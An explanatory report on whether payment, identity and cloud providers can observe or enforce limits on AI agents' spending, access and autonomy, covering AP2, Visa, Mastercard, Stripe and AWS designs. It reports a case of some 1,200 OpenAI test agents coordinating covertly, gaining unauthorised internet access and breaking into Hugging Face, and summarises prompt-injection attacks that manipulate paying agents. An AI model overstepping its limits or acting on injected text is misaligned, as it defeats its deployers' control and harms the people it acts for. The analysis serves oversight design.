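# Can payment, identity and cloud providers reveal or enforce limits on AI agents' autonomy?

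## What is an autonomy cap, and why can outsiders rarely see one?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or services to reach a goal, with limited human supervision. A system that opens a booking site, compares hotel rooms and pays for one is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. Any organisation that runs agents has to decide how much they may do before a person steps in, and it normally keeps that decision private.

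The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses that a system completes tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. The choice of definition affects the count. If a firm promises to run no more than 20 agents, a system that starts five helpers to share a task could count as one agent or six. A more precise unit is the agent instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own task, tools and history.

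An autonomy cap is an upper limit on an agent's delegated authority, for example on its spending, access or running time. Delegated authority is what the agent is allowed to do for its principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues, even if it never does it. A purchasing agent with a company card and no spending limit has authority over the whole balance, even if it has made only small purchases. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent, for itself or for its users.

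### Autonomy, capability and tools

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. Simple, well-defined tasks can be left to a mediocre agent running unattended. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which is the range of tools an agent holds. In its example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and very little agency.

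Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, the tools and the request fixed (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the user's part:

- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a page on request.
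- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent draw up a plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and carries out the work, and turns to the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent involves the user only when it needs a password, hits a failure it cannot get past, or reaches a consequential action that requires a sign-off.
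- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Organisations can build such a scale into their own rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts in-house agents into risk tiers, adopts these five levels and applies stricter governance to the higher ones.

An agent's level of autonomy does not measure how much damage it could do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, therefore add a second five-step scale, for agency. It runs from reasoning only over text the user supplies, through read-only access to outside sources, to actions that are hard to undo, such as final filings and payments. The two scales interact because people have fewer chances to catch an agent's errors when it runs with less supervision. Safin and Balta consider an unattended agent workable if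 it only reads new legislation and posts briefings, but they rate one that writes to procurement records at every step as the hardest kind to deploy. A cap on autonomy alone would treat these two agents alike, so useful caps have to cover tools and money as well as human involvement.

### What a cap can limit, and where the limit sits

| What the cap limits | Example | Where a deployer can set it |
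|---|---|---|
| Money | At most $500 a day per agent | Purchasing software, spending policy |
| Data and systems | May read the customer database but not change it | Permission settings, the list of tools the agent receives |
| Running time | Stops after four hours | The program that starts and stops agents |
| Number of agents | No more than 20 instances at once | The same program, or a staff rule |
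| Passing authority to other agents | Helpers get read-only access | Prompt, settings for helper agents |
| Action without approval | A person confirms every deletion | Permission settings, team rules |

Caps set in these places differ in strength. A prompt gives the model written instructions, which it can fail to follow. Permission settings are part of the software around the model, which can block an action or hold it until someone responds. An internal policy binds staff, but it affects the agent only if someone turns it into a setting.

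Approval caps also vary in how precisely anyone could test them. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent pauses based on its own assessment that it should not continue. An auditor can test a checkpoint by looking for work that passed the step without a review, but escalation has no fixed step to check. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, "user" can also mean another AI agent, so a rule that an agent needs approval is weaker than a rule that it needs a person's approval.

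Outsiders cannot see any of this. An online shop that receives an order learns the item, the price and the means of payment. The prompt, the settings and the policy stay with the deployer, and the same order could come from an agent with a $100 limit or one with no limit. An agent's actions can show that it had at least a certain amount of authority, but not directly where that authority ends.

Agents that never deal with the outside world are even harder to observe. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI companies first use their most advanced research systems internally, so AI systems could take over much of AI research without outsiders noticing. They argue that existing reporting laws either cover such internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must report. They also describe a case in which a deployer's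 limits failed. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An outsider who knew OpenAI's rules for those tests would still have misjudged what the agents could do.

Feng and colleagues propose a partial remedy, an "autonomy certificate" that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party would issue it after testing a private copy of the agent against the developer's evidence. They add that a new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and they leave open how to verify a claimed level. The certificate describes the agent as the developer submitted it, so an outsider could find out whether a deployer has since loosened a setting only through continued access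 to the deployer's systems or to somebody else's record.

### How much autonomy people actually grant

The best recent evidence suggests that an outsider can't guess a firm's caps from its line of business, because people who use agents for the same kind of work give them different amounts of authority. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands. Respondents rated the autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

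Developers' answers covered the whole scale for every activity. They most often granted high autonomy, a rating of 4 or 5, in testing, where 53% did so but 12% supervised closely. In planning, only 34% granted high autonomy, but 13% let the agent work independently. In a statistical model by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in answers, and differences between activities for 2.1%.

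That leaves about 70% unexplained by either a developer's general habit or the type of activity. Some of it may be measurement error, and some may come from developers trusting an agent with one activity but not another. The respondents also came from many workplaces, so part of what looks like personal habit could be an employer's policy. Even so, the type of activity explains so little that knowing a company uses agents to test software gives an outsider very little idea of how much authority it has given them.

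The survey also suggests that an organisation may not have a single cap to disclose. Wu and colleagues note that many coding agents set permissions for a whole session or project, and they advise teams to agree on permissions together rather than leave them to individual habit. Where a team has no such agreement, the effective limit may differ from person to person, and management may not know what it is. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what agents did, compared with 63% who required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% who restricted what agents could access.

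Approval requirements may be weaker than they look. Of all respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The most common type, at 36%, was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, which is where an agent's work first touches other organisations. Developers who granted more autonomy did not compensate with more safeguards. A company could therefore truthfully say that a person approves every risky action, even if that person does so without checking it.

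These are self-reports from volunteers, mostly in the United States, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the sample represents all developers. The survey covers coding agents and does not ask about spending. It is better evidence of wide variation in practice than of any particular percentage.

### Why outsiders might want to check

One reason comes from the debate over how fast AI should advance. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" but does not propose caps on delegation. The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do much of the research that produces better AI systems, and that no company or country will slow down alone.

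Other proposals come closer. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, focuses on capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to develop ways to "pace and constrain scale-ups" of automated AI research and to prepare tools for verifying that companies comply with any agreement to slow down.

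A cap on how much research a company hands to AI limits delegation, and it could constrain the company even if its models stayed the same. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that AI systems did on their own, with people supervising only at a high level. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. A regulator could in principle cap it. But Anthropic produced the figures itself, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would want better evidence than a competitor's own report.

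### A firm with four limits

Suppose that a firm publishes the following limits on its agents:

- It runs at most 20 agents.
- Each agent may spend at most $500 a day.
- A person must approve any purchase above $100.
- Credentials, the data that other systems accept as proof of an agent's identity or permission, expire after 24 hours.

Under these limits, twenty agents at $500 each can spend $10,000 a day. Because only purchases above $100 need approval, they can spend all of it in purchases of exactly $100 without human review. The 24-hour expiry limits the harm from a stolen credential, but if the firm's software renews credentials automatically, an agent can keep running for months.

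Revealing a limit means giving someone outside the firm evidence of what an agent did or was permitted to do, while enforcing it means refusing any action that exceeds it, whatever the agent or its deployer intends. If an agent has a $500 spending limit, a card statement showing that it spent $620 reveals the breach, but only after the money has gone. A payment company that declines every charge beyond $500 enforces the limit, and can do so without telling the public that the limit exists. A block in the firm's own software may stop the agent, but it doesn't count as enforcement here because the firm can rewrite the rule whenever it likes.

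An outsider could not check any of the four claims from the announcement alone. Any check needs a control point, a place where the agent's action must pass through a party other than its deployer, and where that party can record or refuse the action. The spending limit has an obvious candidate, since a purchase from another company usually involves a bank or payment processor. The 24-hour expiry also has one when another company issues the credentials, because the issuer knows when they lapse. Human approval is harder to check because it happens inside the firm, and a $140 charge looks the same to the bank whether or not anyone read the request. The limit of 20 agents has no natural control point. A single purchase or login doesn't show how many other agents the firm is running at that moment, and if the firm divides its agents among several cloud providers, each provider can count only some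 of them.

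## Why might outside providers be able to check what an organisation delegates?

When an agent buys a plane ticket, the airline keeps its own record of the sale, which the deployer cannot edit. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) saw dealings like this as a way to govern agents. They wanted governments and the public to know who uses agents, where, how and why, and they examined three measures that could supply this information.

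An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent and, in stronger forms, which agent. Real-time monitoring checks what an agent does as it happens, so someone can step in. An activity log records the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Chan and colleagues called for more research on how these measures would work and what harm they might do, and did not recommend adopting them immediately.

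Under the proposal, an identifier can link to an "agent card", which describes the agent and may list its tools, intended scope and permissions. Logs and monitoring mostly show actions, so an outsider is most likely to learn the agent's limits from the card.

Monitoring suits clear rules because the monitor has to decide immediately. The paper's examples include usage caps and limits on tools. A monitor could also flag an agent that makes a large payment, uses a lot of computing power or starts many helpers. The agent would then stay paused until the deployer confirmed that the user had approved, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud.

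Logs can record how long an agent has run, which anyone enforcing a time limit would need to know. But a user can stop one agent and start another with the same instructions and memory. An investigator would have to link the two agents' logs to see that the second continued the first one's work.

### What each party sees

The deployer can in principle see everything its agent receives and produces, although it may choose not to store this information. An online service sees only the requests that reach it.

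The deployer's view is also incomplete. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company whose agent passes malicious code to somebody else's agent does not see what the code does there. Outside parties therefore have some evidence that the deployer lacks.

This division makes a cap harder to check. The party that set the cap has the most information, but it may have reasons to misreport the cap. The independent parties each have only part of the information.

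Even seeing everything an agent does would not keep it within its limit. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the law and economics of human agents, such as employees and trustees, to AI. Kolt warns that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent or penalise them, and doubts that penalties would deter an AI agent, which does not by default value money or freedom. If that is right, refusing an action is more reliable than punishing the agent afterwards, though a fine could still deter the firm that runs it.

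### Making access conditional

A provider can set conditions for using its own service without knowing everything an organisation delegates to agents. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that online services could act as distributed enforcers, each admitting only agents that meet certain requirements. A bank, for example, might turn away agents that lack an identifier from a deployer it trusts, and the identifier might confirm that the agent has permission to make payments. This could also reach people who download a model and run an agent themselves, without going through an AI company that could monitor it, because they would still need the bank to make payments.

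The weakness is that an agent can use a website the way a person does. A bank that cannot tell agents from people cannot apply a rule for agents. The bank could ask for proof of identity before risky actions, but an agent might forge a document or use a stolen one. Chan and colleagues expected many users to choose interfaces built for software because they are more convenient. This is plausible for ordinary businesses but much less so for a firm that wants to hide how much authority its agents have.

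### Rules outside the agent

In 2025, Chan and colleagues generalised the idea to "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols that are external to agents and shape how they interact with the world. They compare training and prompting an agent to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which work from outside the driver.

Such infrastructure can attribute an action to an agent and to the person or company responsible for it. It can also shape how the agent interacts with others, and help people detect and remedy harm, for example by reversing a payment. The proposals include certificates of autonomy, much like the one Feng and colleagues suggest.

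A firm can build some of these systems purely for internal use, which may give it better control of its agents but gives outsiders no new evidence. To check a cap, outsiders need systems that several organisations share. Chan and colleagues expect those to be harder to introduce because organisations may use incompatible protocols.

For example, a payment company could create an agent channel, a separate software interface for agents, and keep its website for people. Similar separation is common elsewhere. Some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks, and home routers offer a guest network with fewer privileges. With a separate channel, the company could count what agents do, require identifiers from them, and shut them out in an emergency without cutting off human customers. It could also apply a $500 daily limit to every account on the channel without first working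 out which customers are agents.

This depends on agents using the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster and more reliable, and tightening the limits on the human route. They also warn that the opportunity might be brief. In 2025, deployers had a reason to prefer a special channel because agents still struggled with websites designed for people, but that reason weakens as agents improve.

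### The argument from finance

Payments may be the most promising place to start. Denton argued this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. He works in the Bank's payments operations division, but the post gives his own view, not the Bank's.

Denton begins with computing power, which governments can use to control the training of large models. Computing power can be detected and measured, its supply chain is concentrated, and access to it can be denied. But this control is less effective once a model exists, because better prompts and new tools can make the model more capable with little extra computing. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls such gains "unhobbling".

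Money is one of these tools. An agent that can pay could hire people, advertise, or rent computers to run more copies of itself. Denton argues that financial activity has the same four properties as computing power. Payments can be measured, so a rule can specify an amount. They pass through a small group of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to look for illegal transfers and block them. People could therefore give an agent access to money and later take it away, which Denton calls "reversible unhobbling".

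He adds that withdrawing access could serve as a de facto kill switch, because AI systems without it cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. That claim is too strong, because an agent can write software or copy files without paying anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so through unauthorised internet access, not a purchase. The argument is much stronger for agents whose work depends on spending.

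Denton argues that most hiring and procurement still involves regulated finance, even though people can use cryptocurrency to bypass banks. He adds that the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can act as control points. He accepts that this may not always be enough.

Payment records also don't show whether anyone approved a purchase. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A card company would have had no reason to decline that order unless someone had told it the purchase needed approval.

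### Observing flows and blocking them

Denton takes part of his argument from a theory of international politics. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how global networks come to depend on a few heavily used points, which they call hubs. For example, a bank gains more from joining a messaging system that other banks already use, so the largest system attracts the most newcomers. Leaving it becomes difficult because a rival is of little use until many other banks move too.

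States that control a hub can exploit it in two ways. They can gather information from whatever passes through it (the panopticon effect), and they can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

Governments have used SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, both to obtain information about payments and to cut banks off. By 2016 it served some 11,000 financial institutions. When an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused and compared itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained the data by subpoena. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

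SWIFT already had the records and the ability to disconnect a bank, but it used them in this way only because governments made it. Farrell and Newman therefore attribute the power to states, and only to those with legal or physical control over a hub and suitable domestic institutions. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses a broader definition, under which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network. That definition would cover a payment company acting on its own initiative, but SWIFT's history gives little reason to expect that.

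One effect can also exist without the other. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could compel internet companies to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off. A provider that can reveal what an agent did may likewise be unable to stop the agent, or have no duty to.

An autonomy cap also requires more precision than sanctions do. Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT stops all its messages, whereas limiting an agent to $500 a day means accepting the first $500 and refusing the rest. SWIFT's records also don't show how much each bank had authorised its staff to send, only what the bank sent.

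### Do identity and cloud services have the same properties?

Denton's four properties hold less well outside finance, and even there they do not all hold for agents.

What an organisation delegates is only partly quantifiable. Payment companies count money and cloud providers can count machines and hours, but neither figure gives the number of agents. Chan and colleagues note that several agent instances can share the same hardware, so a firm's 20 agents could all run on one machine. Credential issuers can count credentials and set expiry times, but access varies mostly in kind. For example, no single number captures the difference between permission to read a customer database and permission to delete it.

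Payment and cloud services look more concentrated than identity services. Farrell and Newman count Visa, Mastercard and SWIFT among the crucial intermediaries of global finance, though Denton gives no market shares. They also cite an estimate that 70% of web traffic passes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia, but the estimate comes from a 2016 magazine article whose title refers to traffic through Loudoun County, not through Amazon. Web traffic is also a poor guide to where agents run. Chan and colleagues describe the market for computing as dominated by a handful of providers, but a firm can buy its own machines. Many websites accept a Google login, but an organisation can issue credentials for its own systems without involving anyone else.

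Providers can detect when someone uses their service, because they have to authorise it or bill for it, but it is harder to detect that the user is an agent. An agent with an employee's card and password can look just like the employee. Cloud providers can spot a very large deployment from the computing power it consumes, but a small one may look like any other software.

Payment, identity and cloud services are excludable, meaning that providers can withhold them. A card company can decline a charge, an issuer can revoke a credential, and a cloud provider can suspend an account. The effect depends on what alternatives the customer or its agent has. If a firm gives its agent cards from two banks, each with a $500 daily limit, the agent can spend $1,000 a day even though both banks enforce their limits. An access token typically works at one service, so revoking it doesn't affect the agent's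 access to others. A suspended cloud customer can move to a competitor or to its own hardware, at some cost and delay.

Payments fit Denton's argument best, but payment companies are not the best source of information on every limit. A credential issuer has to know what access it is granting, so it has a record of the permission itself. A payment company has such a record only if the customer sets a limit with it. Cloud providers are better placed to measure running time because they bill for it.

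### Which provider could check which cap?

In the table, **A** means a provider could see the action, **P** means it could see the permission, and **R** means it could refuse the action. Brackets mean this depends on the deployer's setup, and a dash means the provider has no obvious way to check. The marks show what each provider could do from its position, whether or not any company does it today, and cover only activity that passes through that provider.

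Providers can count agents only if each one has its own card, credential, account or machine. They can tell whether a person approved an action only if they ask that person directly, in a way that the agent cannot answer on their behalf. A credential issuer can see an agent's helpers if they request their own credentials, but not if they use the main agent's.

A **P** also has a narrow meaning. If an access token lets an agent delete records but the firm's prompt forbids it, the online service's provider knows only what the token allows.

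| Cap on | Payment company | Credential issuer | Online service | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A (P) R | (P) | A (P) R | A (P) R, for its own charges |
| Data and systems | – | P R, when granting or renewing access | A P R | (A) (P) (R) |
| Running time | – | (R), by refusing to renew access | – | A (P) R |
| Number of agents | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) |
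| Passing authority to other agents | – | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) | – |
| Action without approval | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) | (A) (P) (R) |

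## What do payment systems record and limit when an agent spends money?

Every card payment passes through several companies, and most of them can record or decline it. During 2025 and 2026, card networks and technology firms began adapting card payments for agents, mainly by attaching signed evidence of what the customer allowed. An outsider who wants to check an agent's spending cap therefore needs to know which company holds that evidence and what it contains.

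### One purchase through a card network

Suppose an agent at the firm with four limits buys a $90 keyboard while nobody is watching. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes such a purchase from the first permission to the bank's approval. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The purchase would go like this:

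1. The agent drafts conditions for the purchase, such as acceptable products, shops and prices. An approval screen shows them to an employee, who confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. This produces a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions. The mandate names the agent's own cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without that key.
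2. The agent picks a keyboard. The merchant signs a description of the order and its price, and the agent signs a final mandate for exactly that order.
3. The agent sends its payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks the final one against the employee's conditions. The wallet then obtains a payment token from the card network. The token stands in for the card number and works only for this purchase.
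4. The merchant checks that the agent's mandate matches the order and meets the employee's conditions on products and shops. It passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this order.
5. The processor sends the charge through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the firm its card. The message can include a signal that an agent is involved. The issuer approves the charge, declines it or asks the cardholder to confirm it.
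6. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts, which record whether they accepted the mandates.

For privacy, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the evidence into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed order, so an investigator can match them in a dispute.

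| Party | What it can keep | What it learns about the limit | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm and its agent | Both mandates, both receipts, internal instructions | Everything | Yes, under rules the firm can change |
| Merchant | The order and the checkout mandate | Permitted products and shops | Yes |
| Credential provider | The payment mandate and its receipt | Any spending limit in the mandate | Yes |
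| Card network | The charge, and the payment mandate if it receives one | Any spending limit in the mandate | Yes |
| Issuer | The charge and its own decision | Any limit the customer set on the card | Yes |

Of the parties in the table, only the firm automatically has both halves. An investigator who doesn't trust the firm would have to ask the merchant for one half and a payment company for the other. AP2 has no automated way to request the checkout mandate yet, and it doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records.

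### Who sets the limit, and who refuses a payment above it?

The customer normally sets the limit, and can put it on the card or in the mandate. If the limit is on the card, the issuer knows its exact value, keeps a running total and declines any payment that would take the total above it. The merchant learns only that the payment failed.

A limit in a mandate is sent with the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a customer can set, including a maximum for each payment, a total budget, how often the agent may pay, and which merchants and cards it may use. In the worked example, a mandate allows up to $200 at one shop for an hour, and 13 seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. The credential provider sees both the $200 limit and the $199 payment, while an ordinary card record would show only the amount spent.

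This is unusually direct evidence of delegated authority, but it covers only one mandate. The firm may have signed others, and AP2 requires the agent to show only the conditions that matter for the current purchase. The current version of AP2 also has no rules for passing the mandate on when a purchasing agent hands the task to a helper. The same page defines the maximum payment in cents but gives an example of "100.50", apparently in dollars. A company that confused cents with dollars would misread the limit by a factor of 100.

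A total budget is harder to enforce than a limit on a single payment. Whoever checks it must add up every earlier payment under the same mandate, and two requests that arrive together can each seem to fit within the remaining budget even when their sum exceeds it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe this problem in *Provable Authority* (2026) and propose setting the money aside before approving either request. They work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the problem isn't specific to its product.

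AP2 makes the shopping agent's own software responsible for not signing overlapping payments. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject such payments, but AP2 does not require it. The software's check can protect a firm from its own faulty agent because it runs in ordinary code outside the language model. It gives much less assurance to someone who distrusts the firm, since the firm may control that code.

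### What do the main designs prove?

The designs differ in whether they identify the agent, record the customer's wishes or set a limit.

AP2 focuses on what the user wants and the limits on what the agent may buy. Its first version mainly covered purchases that a person approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made when the person is absent. AP2 is designed to constrain agents whether or not they are trustworthy, and merchants and other protocols decide which agents to admit.

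Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants decide whether to admit an agent. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, an approved agent digitally signs its requests, and the merchant uses the agent's public key to check that each request is authentic and unaltered. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants check these signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent also indicates whether it wants to browse or buy, and can tell the merchant whether the customer already has an account there.

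Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* reproduces a request whose signature covers the website and page, the time, an expiry one hour later and a one-time value that prevents reuse. None of the fields contains a spending limit. A merchant can conclude that Visa knows the agent, but not that the agent may spend $500.

Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens, according to the third-party guide Legal Context Protocol. A second Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, records what the customer authorised. The customer's bank signs a credential that ties the customer to a card and lasts about a year. The customer then signs the instructions, including limits on the amount.

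Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a software index's copy of the project's summary, describes two modes. In immediate mode, the customer confirms the final purchase. In autonomous mode, the agent chooses products within the customer's limits and adds its own signed record. The design resembles AP2, and Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* notes that no single participant sees the whole record here either. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the design as usable on other payment networks too.

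OpenAI and Stripe introduced a simpler shared payment token in September 2025 with their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy through an assistant such as ChatGPT. The token lets one seller charge up to a maximum amount before it expires, without revealing the card number. The payment company that issues the token knows the maximum and can refuse a larger charge, but the token does not contain the customer's wider instructions.

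| Design | Identity | Intent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Who vouches for the customer's approval, and which key the agent uses | Signed conditions and the final order | Amount, budget, frequency, merchants, dates |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent | Whether the agent is browsing or buying | None in Cloudflare's example |
| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | A registered agent, and a customer tied to a card | Signed instructions and the resulting purchase | Conditions the customer signs, including amount |
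| Shared payment token | The seller that may charge | Little beyond the purchase itself | Maximum amount, one seller, expiry |

### How much are they used?

Published specifications and trials are much easier to find than evidence of routine use. On 28 July 2026, Lumar, a website-analysis company that tracks new web standards, described AP2 as being in "early pilots" and had found no verified production deployment by a third party. Mastercard seems to have got further with at least one bank. *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, reports that a pilot with Santander in March 2026 sent an agent's payment through Mastercard's live network with nobody present.

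The first version of Visa's published specifications covers only Visa's own network. OpenAI launched purchases in ChatGPT with the shared payment token in September 2025. An agent that types an ordinary card number into a checkout page uses none of these designs. None of the specifications and announcements described here gives the number or value of agent payments, so they do not show what share of agents' spending leaves such records.

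### Can a valid mandate still be wrong?

A signature shows that nobody has altered a mandate since someone signed it, but not that the agent understood its instructions. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security study of AP2's first version, likewise notes that the protocol gives strong guarantees about which payment goes through but does not constrain how the agent decides on it.

A product page or a message from another agent can contain text written to redirect an agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection. AP2's designers assume they cannot prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the loss.

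In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and demonstrated the eight that reached a high risk score in at least one configuration. They conclude that a purchase with valid signatures may still not reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it. Earlier researchers had got an agent to change its product rankings and leak user data despite signed mandates. Others had found ways to reuse a mandate, and version 0.2 added defences against this.

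Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. They showed that the attacks can work, but did not measure how often the attacks would succeed against a bank or large retailer with other fraud controls.

These findings weaken a mandate as proof of the user's intent more than as a spending limit. An agent tricked into buying the wrong shoes for $199 still cannot pay $250 under a $200 mandate if the credential provider enforces the limit. But the limit itself may be wrong, because the agent drafts the mandate. A manipulated agent could propose a $2,000 limit when the user asked for $200, and if the user signs without noticing, every later check will enforce the $2,000 limit.

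### Payments between machines

Agents also buy services from other software, such as a database lookup or a few minutes of computing time. These purchases can cost less than a cent and don't need a shopping cart. A limit on each payment does little to control total spending when an agent can make thousands of payments, so someone has to keep a running total.

x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, builds payment into an ordinary web request. The agent asks for something, the service replies with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the service delivers. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, typically one dollar.

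The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, follows a similar sequence. The same day, Visa (2026) released an extension that lets agents pay by card through the protocol. Paying by card brings the card network and the issuer back into the payment, along with any limit on the card. Mastercard also has a product for this market, Agent Pay for Machines.

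Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is the clearest example of an outside company enforcing a spending cap. AWS's *Create a payment session* explains how a customer opens a session, a set period in which an agent may make payments. One example session has a $100 limit and expires after 60 minutes. Once the agent reaches the limit or the time runs out, AWS denies further payments in that session. The customer can look up how much the agent has spent and how much remains.

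AWS therefore sees the agent's payments and its permission, and can refuse a payment whatever the agent intends. NCFA, a Canadian fintech association, says AWS controls the spending rules while the customer supplies the wallet.

The customer still decides how strict the limits are. Setting a budget is optional, although AWS's *create_payment_session* requires a session expiry between 15 minutes and eight hours. To let an agent spend $500 over a full day, a firm would need at least three sessions with budgets adding up to $500. If it instead gave each session a $500 budget, the agent could spend $1,500 even with AWS enforcing every budget correctly. One of AWS's tools can also create sessions automatically with a default limit.

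Anyone AWS allowed to inspect its records would see the extra sessions, but not payments from a wallet the firm used elsewhere. AWS released the service as a preview in May 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026).

### Could agents avoid these companies by using cryptocurrency?

An agent can hold cryptocurrency and pay under a pseudonym without going through a bank. Denton argues that exchanges can still act as control points, and that decentralised payment networks are likely to become concentrated over time, which would give stablecoin issuers a similar role.

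Products launched in 2026 partly support him. A firm can give its agents stablecoins through AWS, using a wallet from Coinbase or Stripe. Stripe also helped create the Machine Payments Protocol. Firms that choose these services for convenience put large companies back between the agent and the seller. Visa wrote in March 2026 that most commerce still takes place on cards, though it has a commercial interest in making that claim.

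These examples cover only firms that choose such a service. A firm can run its own wallet, and an exchange would then see much less than a card issuer does. If the firm bought $10,000 of stablecoins, the exchange would record the purchase but not whether the agents spent the money in a day or a month. The stablecoins could also circulate for a long time before anyone converted them back to dollars, especially if the companies that sell data and computing to agents pay their own suppliers in stablecoins.

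Stablecoin issuers are better placed to see and stop payments. Many stablecoins run on public blockchains, where anyone can see transfers between addresses, and the issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can freeze an address. But an issuer would have to learn from someone else which addresses belong to the firm's agents. Freezing an address, like disconnecting a bank from SWIFT, also blocks payments of every size, so it is a poor way to enforce a $500 limit.

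Denton suggests that smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, might help. A wallet programmed to release at most $500 a day would enforce that limit exactly, but the firm could still spend more if it were able to replace the program or fund a second wallet.

His reply therefore applies better to stopping an agent than to holding it to a particular cap. It is unclear how much spending the reply covers, because neither AWS nor Visa gives figures for agents' stablecoin payments.

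### The $500 limit

A card issuer can enforce the firm's daily limit almost exactly if each agent has its own card. The issuer then declines any charge that would take a card's total for the day above $500. A shared card with a $10,000 limit would cap the 20 agents' combined spending at the same level but would let one agent spend all of it. Some merchants, such as hotels, may make a final charge that is higher than the amount the issuer first approved, so the firm would have to block them or accept small overruns.

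AP2's standard conditions fit this rule less well. The budget covers the whole life of a mandate and doesn't reset each day. Setting the frequency to daily limits the agent to one payment a day, which is too strict for a firm that allows several. The firm could sign a new $500 mandate every day with a 24-hour expiry, or someone could define a daily budget condition, since AP2 allows new ones. Companies that don't recognise the new condition must refuse the payment, so it would work only with companies that had adopted it.

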